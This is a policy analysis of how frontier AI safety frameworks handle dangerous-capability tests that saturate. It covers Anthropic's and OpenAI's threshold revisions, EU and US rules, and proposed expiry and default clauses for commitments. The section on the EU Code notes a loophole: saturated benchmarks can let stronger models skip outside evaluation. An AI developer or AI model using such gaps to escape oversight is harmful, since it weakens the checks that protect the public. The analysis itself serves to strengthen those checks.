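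Outsiders can check the reasoning behind a judgement more easily than the evidence. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table showing which evidence it could discuss. Anthropic said it made heavy redactions because the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR's summary of its tests on Mythos 5.2 was even less independent, because Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

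### Rewriting the commitment

Anthropic has reduced the role of fixed tests in its policy several times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the main steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stopped naming the deciding tests in advance and required a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It also began allowing six months between full assessments instead of three. |
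| March 2025 | It dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. |
| February 2026 | It rewrote the whole policy, separating its own plans from what it recommends for the industry. |
| July 2026 | It revised the AI research threshold, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize". |

Anthropic said it made the first change because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Tests fixed beforehand could also miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. These are good reasons not to write a particular benchmark into a policy, but the change meant that outsiders no longer knew in advance which result would require action.

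The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic gave three reasons for it: the capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. On safeguards, it cited the research organisation RAND's finding that the strictest security standard for protecting AI models was "currently not possible". GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow.

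The rewrite took effect less than three weeks after the release of Opus 4.6, and the policy's threshold for AI research no longer depends on whether a model can replace an entry-level researcher. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed in the way described above. Under the July revision, a model would not cross the threshold by preventing a slowdown in progress, however much work it was doing.

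This is a much higher bar than doing an entry-level job, and the change removed the question the 16-person survey was meant to answer. But Anthropic also added a separate, lower threshold for models that could carry out serious sabotage, whether or not they could replace researchers. The company would therefore still have to argue that a model like Opus 4.6 was safe, but on different grounds.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category under its framework, saying it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour and use instead. Persuasion had been rated Medium, and the median forecaster in the AI Digest survey described earlier had given a 40% chance that it would reach High that year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's stated reason was unrelated to test saturation, but removing a category has the same effect as losing every test in it, because the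 framework no longer requires anyone to show whether models are becoming dangerously persuasive.

A developer that rewrites its commitment also changes what it has to prove. Anthropic's policy now calls for strong arguments that a model is safe, and the company accepts that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument. Outsiders can compare successive versions of the policy and read the risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

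Outside review of those reports is mandatory in only a few cases, such as when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic and its governing bodies decide whether both conditions are met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Anthropic has let METR review its work without having found that any model crossed the threshold, but a promise to arrange voluntary reviews is weaker than a requirement.

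### The dispute over precaution

The main argument for treating a threshold as crossed is that the developer's commitment still takes effect when the test can no longer rule out danger. The developer can add safeguards before it knows whether the model is dangerous, and an unnecessary safeguard usually does less harm than a missing one. With Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it could put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, and it gained experience with the safeguards before it was confident that it needed them. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. If it had waited for that conclusion, it might have gone 16 months without the safeguards.

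In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release Opus 4.6 with its existing safeguards, but thought the company's system for deciding this had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

Critics of precautionary ratings think the ratings make the threshold meaningless. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Anthropic's wording suggests that the difference no longer matters much to the company. On September 1 it judged that Mythos 5.1 "has" the ability to help with known weapons. Three weeks later it wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5.5 as having the same ability, and it gave the new model the same biological safeguards.

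Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. It now says its uncertainty made the case weak. A company may restrict its own model because it can't rule out a danger, but that uncertainty is unlikely to persuade a competitor to do the same.

A more serious objection is that precaution settles one threshold and leaves the next without a test. Anthropic's 2025 policy anticipated this by requiring a follow-up assessment when the company upgraded a model to ASL-3, to confirm that the model did not need even stronger safeguards. That assessment depends on having a test for the next level, but two months before releasing Opus 4 the company had dropped its commitment to define such tests in advance. By November 2025, six months after the release, it was warning that the next biology threshold was becoming difficult to rule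 out with confidence. OpenAI had a similar experience with hacking. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and could not rule out Critical in August.

Precautions also become more burdensome at each level. Blocking questions about weapons inconveniences some biologists, while safeguards for a Critical model can mean delaying training or restricting a company's most valuable product. Anthropic doubts that it could meet its highest standards alone. A company can therefore treat a low threshold as crossed whenever it is unsure, but at a high threshold it will have a strong incentive to conclude that the model is still below it.

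On this evidence, precaution is the best response when the safeguards already exist and the company can afford them, as with Opus 4. The company still needs a test for the next threshold, and in both biology and hacking, precaution delayed that need by only about six months. If a successor test takes eight months to build, work on it would have to start before the company announces the precautionary rating.

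## Writing commitments that outlast a test

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided what to do about a saturated test after it could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. A developer can make many of these decisions earlier, when it writes the commitment.

### A score or an ability

A score-defined threshold might read "we will add these safeguards if a model solves 60% of test T". Anyone who can see the results can check whether the company kept its promise. An ability-defined threshold might read "we will add these safeguards if a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known pathogen". Lawyers would call the first a rule, like a speed limit, and the second a standard, like a duty to drive carefully.

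A threshold based on a test score can turn out to be too low or too high as the test ages. If harmless models start to score above a 60% threshold, the company has to add safeguards they don't need, and it soon has a good reason to drop the commitment. If a third of the tasks are too faulty to solve, an 80% threshold will never trigger safeguards, however dangerous the models become. The commitment also has to specify how the company runs and grades the test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, crossed one of OpenAI's biology thresholds only if refusals counted as correct answers.

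A threshold defined by what a model can help people do lasts longer than one defined by a test score, because a novice with a pathogen is just as dangerous after the test saturates. But people disagree about what counts as "meaningful help", and the company selling the model usually decides. Adding a number doesn't necessarily solve this, since people also disputed whether progress at Anthropic had doubled.

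It is better to define the threshold by the ability and accept scores as evidence for a limited time. When the test saturates, the company loses some evidence, but the commitment still applies. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly follows this design: its High threshold describes an ability, and its "indicative thresholds" are scores. The company also needs to specify when a score stops counting as evidence and what it must do then.

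### What the EU requires

The most detailed rules are in Europe's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to sort each major risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what models can do, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached, but the Code doesn't name a specific test.

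The last condition matters when a model has reached the top of its developer's scale. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no level above Critical, so going by that text alone, Astra's Critical rating for hacking is already the highest possible.

Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Signatories have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code requires them to forecast when the danger will arrive, but not when the tests will stop working. The public may not see the forecast, because signatories give the EU's AI Office the full framework but have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

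Several provisions deal with ageing tests. Before release, a signatory must explain why the risk is acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must update its report if something seriously undermines the link between its tests and the real world, or if much better testing methods appear. So a good successor test can trigger an update even if the old test still seems to work. In most cases, the signatory must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, and it must review its whole framework at least once a year.

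If a test can no longer rule anything out, a signatory must still determine that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds. That judgement must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. But the signatory makes the judgement itself and may use other kinds of evidence. The deadline for updating a report is only "a reasonable amount of time".

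Saturation creates a loophole in one of the Code's exemptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. If the old model scored 100%, any new model meets this condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, for example, so even a much stronger successor could not score higher on that benchmark. Other conditions narrow the loophole, since the benchmarks must be state of the art and the signatory must have no reason to think the new model is materially riskier. A developer should still leave saturated benchmarks out of this comparison.

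### What the American rules require

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) takes a lighter approach. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses its own thresholds and what would make it update the framework, and must review it every year. The law doesn't name any tests or require developers to make forecasts.

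What happens in California when a test saturates therefore depends on what the developer wrote in its framework. The law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't. A company that writes an expiry clause into its framework can face penalties for ignoring it, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also delete the clause later, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

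New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds, as they do in California, so a saturated test has much the same consequences in both states.

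The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order dated June 2, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

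The White House said on August 3 that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Five days later, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that 132 pages of records, which the government had released after a lawsuit, revealed the framework only "very partly".

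Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the federal threshold is defined by a score or an ability. Saturation would probably do less damage here than in a company's framework, because the government uses the benchmark to decide which models to examine, not to declare them safe. If every new model reached the threshold, the process would cover them all. The order also tells agencies to "maintain" the process, which leaves them free to replace the benchmark.

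A bigger risk is that the benchmark misses dangerous models and nobody notices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

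| Rule | Who sets the threshold | Named test | If a test is used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, in terms of abilities | None | Developer must still show that the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | None | Developer follows or amends its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | None | Much the same as in California |
| US executive order | NSA director | A classified benchmark | Agencies can replace it, and taking part stays voluntary |

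### Clauses for expiry and succession

None of the published rules sets a point at which a particular test stops counting, or a fixed default that applies afterward. A developer can add both to its own framework.

The expiry clause should name an observable trigger, such as a date, a score or a first success. It should usually apply to one model at a time. After GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the Zero Energy cyber range, the range could no longer rule out danger in Astra, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there were still informative. A test should expire for every model only if it turns out to be wrong, for instance if experts show that a model that failed it has the dangerous ability.

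The default clause applies whenever there is no valid test. A strict default requires the developer to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, while a flexible one lets the developer rely on whatever other evidence it has.

A succession clause specifies who chooses the next test, and by when. That person shouldn't also be responsible for selling the model. Similarly, under the EU Code, appointing a senior manager to monitor risk who does not also run the business that creates it helps a signatory show that it has divided responsibilities properly. The deadline should follow from the rule for when to start building the next test, so the clause should apply well before the old test expires.

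The forecast clause should cover both when models will reach the threshold and when each test will stop ruling out danger. Developers can start from METR's (2025) template framework, which is based mainly on the EU Code and includes a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". METR does not present the template as ideal.

Outside reviewers need to see the assumptions behind a test as well as its scores. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, for example that a model can't do the dangerous task if it fails the proxy test. Independent experts would then review the justifications. Reviewers also need time. Under the EU Code, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, but companies often have less time than that before a release. A developer could avoid this problem by having reviewers approve the test before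 the model is ready.

### A model commitment

The following draft is for hacking. The numbers are illustrative.

1. We will apply our strongest hacking safeguards to any model that can take over a well-defended company's network without human help.
2. A test can show that a model lacks this ability only if outside reviewers approved the test in the past six months and before we saw the model's results. The upper 95% confidence limit on the model's success rate must also be below 10%.
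3. If a model fails a test and reviewers find that it has the ability anyway, that test stops counting for all models.
4. If no test shows that a model lacks the ability, we will treat the model as having it. We may stop doing so only if the reviewers accept other evidence and publish their reasons.
5. Within 30 days of any model's first success on a test, our head of risk, who has no commercial role, will name a successor and a completion date, or announce that we have none.
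6. Every six months we will publish a range of dates for when our models will gain the ability and for when each test will stop counting, along with the results of our earlier forecasts.

Suppose OpenAI had adopted this commitment before it finished GPT-6 Astra, and had planned to use the Zero Energy range as its test. Astra was public by September 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's results on that range came only in November. The institute's older range, The Last Ones, was little use because weaker models had already solved it. Because OpenAI would have had no valid test, clause 4 would have required it to apply its strongest safeguards before releasing Astra.

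In November, Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs. Under the commitment, the default would have stayed in place after this result, though it could have been relaxed if Astra had failed. A score-based promise to add safeguards "if a model solves Zero Energy" would have required nothing until November, even though a model that could solve the range had been available since September.

OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical by September based on other evidence, so the commitment would not have changed the rating. The commitment would have mattered more for a company without experts who could build attacks on hardened software.

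The case also shows a problem with clause 2. The institute planned 12 runs for each Astra model, and even if all 12 had failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would have been 22% (1 − 0.05^(1/12)). Getting the limit below 10% takes 29 failures in a row. At Astra's median cost of $429 per run, 29 runs would cost about $12,400, which is affordable but has to be planned for.

OpenAI could have fairly pointed out that the range had no active defenders and a misconfigured router. Clause 4 would have let the company make these points to the reviewers, but not drop the safeguards based on its own argument alone.

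Clause 5 would have given OpenAI 30 days to name a successor, but Zero Energy took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra. The successor might also be solved the first time it is tested, and the default would then continue indefinitely. Clause 6 would probably have produced a bad forecast, since even the institute expected the range to last much longer than it did. The commitment would still have worked, because the default doesn't depend on the forecast being right.

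### Is a strict default fair?

The main objection to clause 4 is that it punishes developers for a shortage of tests. A harmless model would get the same treatment as a dangerous one just because nobody had built a good enough test in time. Small companies would suffer most, since they can't spend millions of dollars building tests on their own.

Barnett and Thiergart go further than clause 4. They argue that regulators could halt development if a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests, and that for high-risk systems the assumptions should hold "with very high probability". But they think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, especially for models acting on their own, so applying their rule today could stop the development of advanced models whatever the tests found. People who think the risk is very high may see that as the right result, but it makes the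 rule more an argument for a general halt than a way to tell safe models from dangerous ones.

How strict the default should be depends partly on what it costs. If safeguards would prevent an incident, they are worth having when

chance of the incident without them > cost of the safeguards ÷ damage from the incident

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If an incident would cause $1 billion in damage, safeguards that cost $20 million are worthwhile when the chance of the incident is above 2%. A pause in development that costs $500 million is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%, or above 1% if the incident would cause $50 billion in damage. These figures ignore deaths and assume that the safeguards always work, but they show why a company might accept a strict default for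 filters and restricted access and still want a way out of a default that halts its research.

A flexible default avoids these drawbacks but lets the developer choose convenient evidence. Suppose each of five independent tests has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the developer can run all five and rely on whichever result it likes, the chance that at least one clears the model is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Even an honest developer could do this if it found the reassuring result more convincing than the others. Naming the evidence in advance and publishing every result would prevent most of this, but a developer that has just lost its only test may have no other evidence to name.

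The strict default is therefore the better starting point for affordable safeguards. The default should also start out strict for a pause or anything else that expensive, but reviewers should have a deadline for considering other evidence. Otherwise a company could wait months for a decision about a harmless model.

A strict default also gives a developer an incentive to find a test that its model fails, and the easiest way to do that is to choose one so hard that failing it rules nothing out. Reviewers should check for this before they approve a test.
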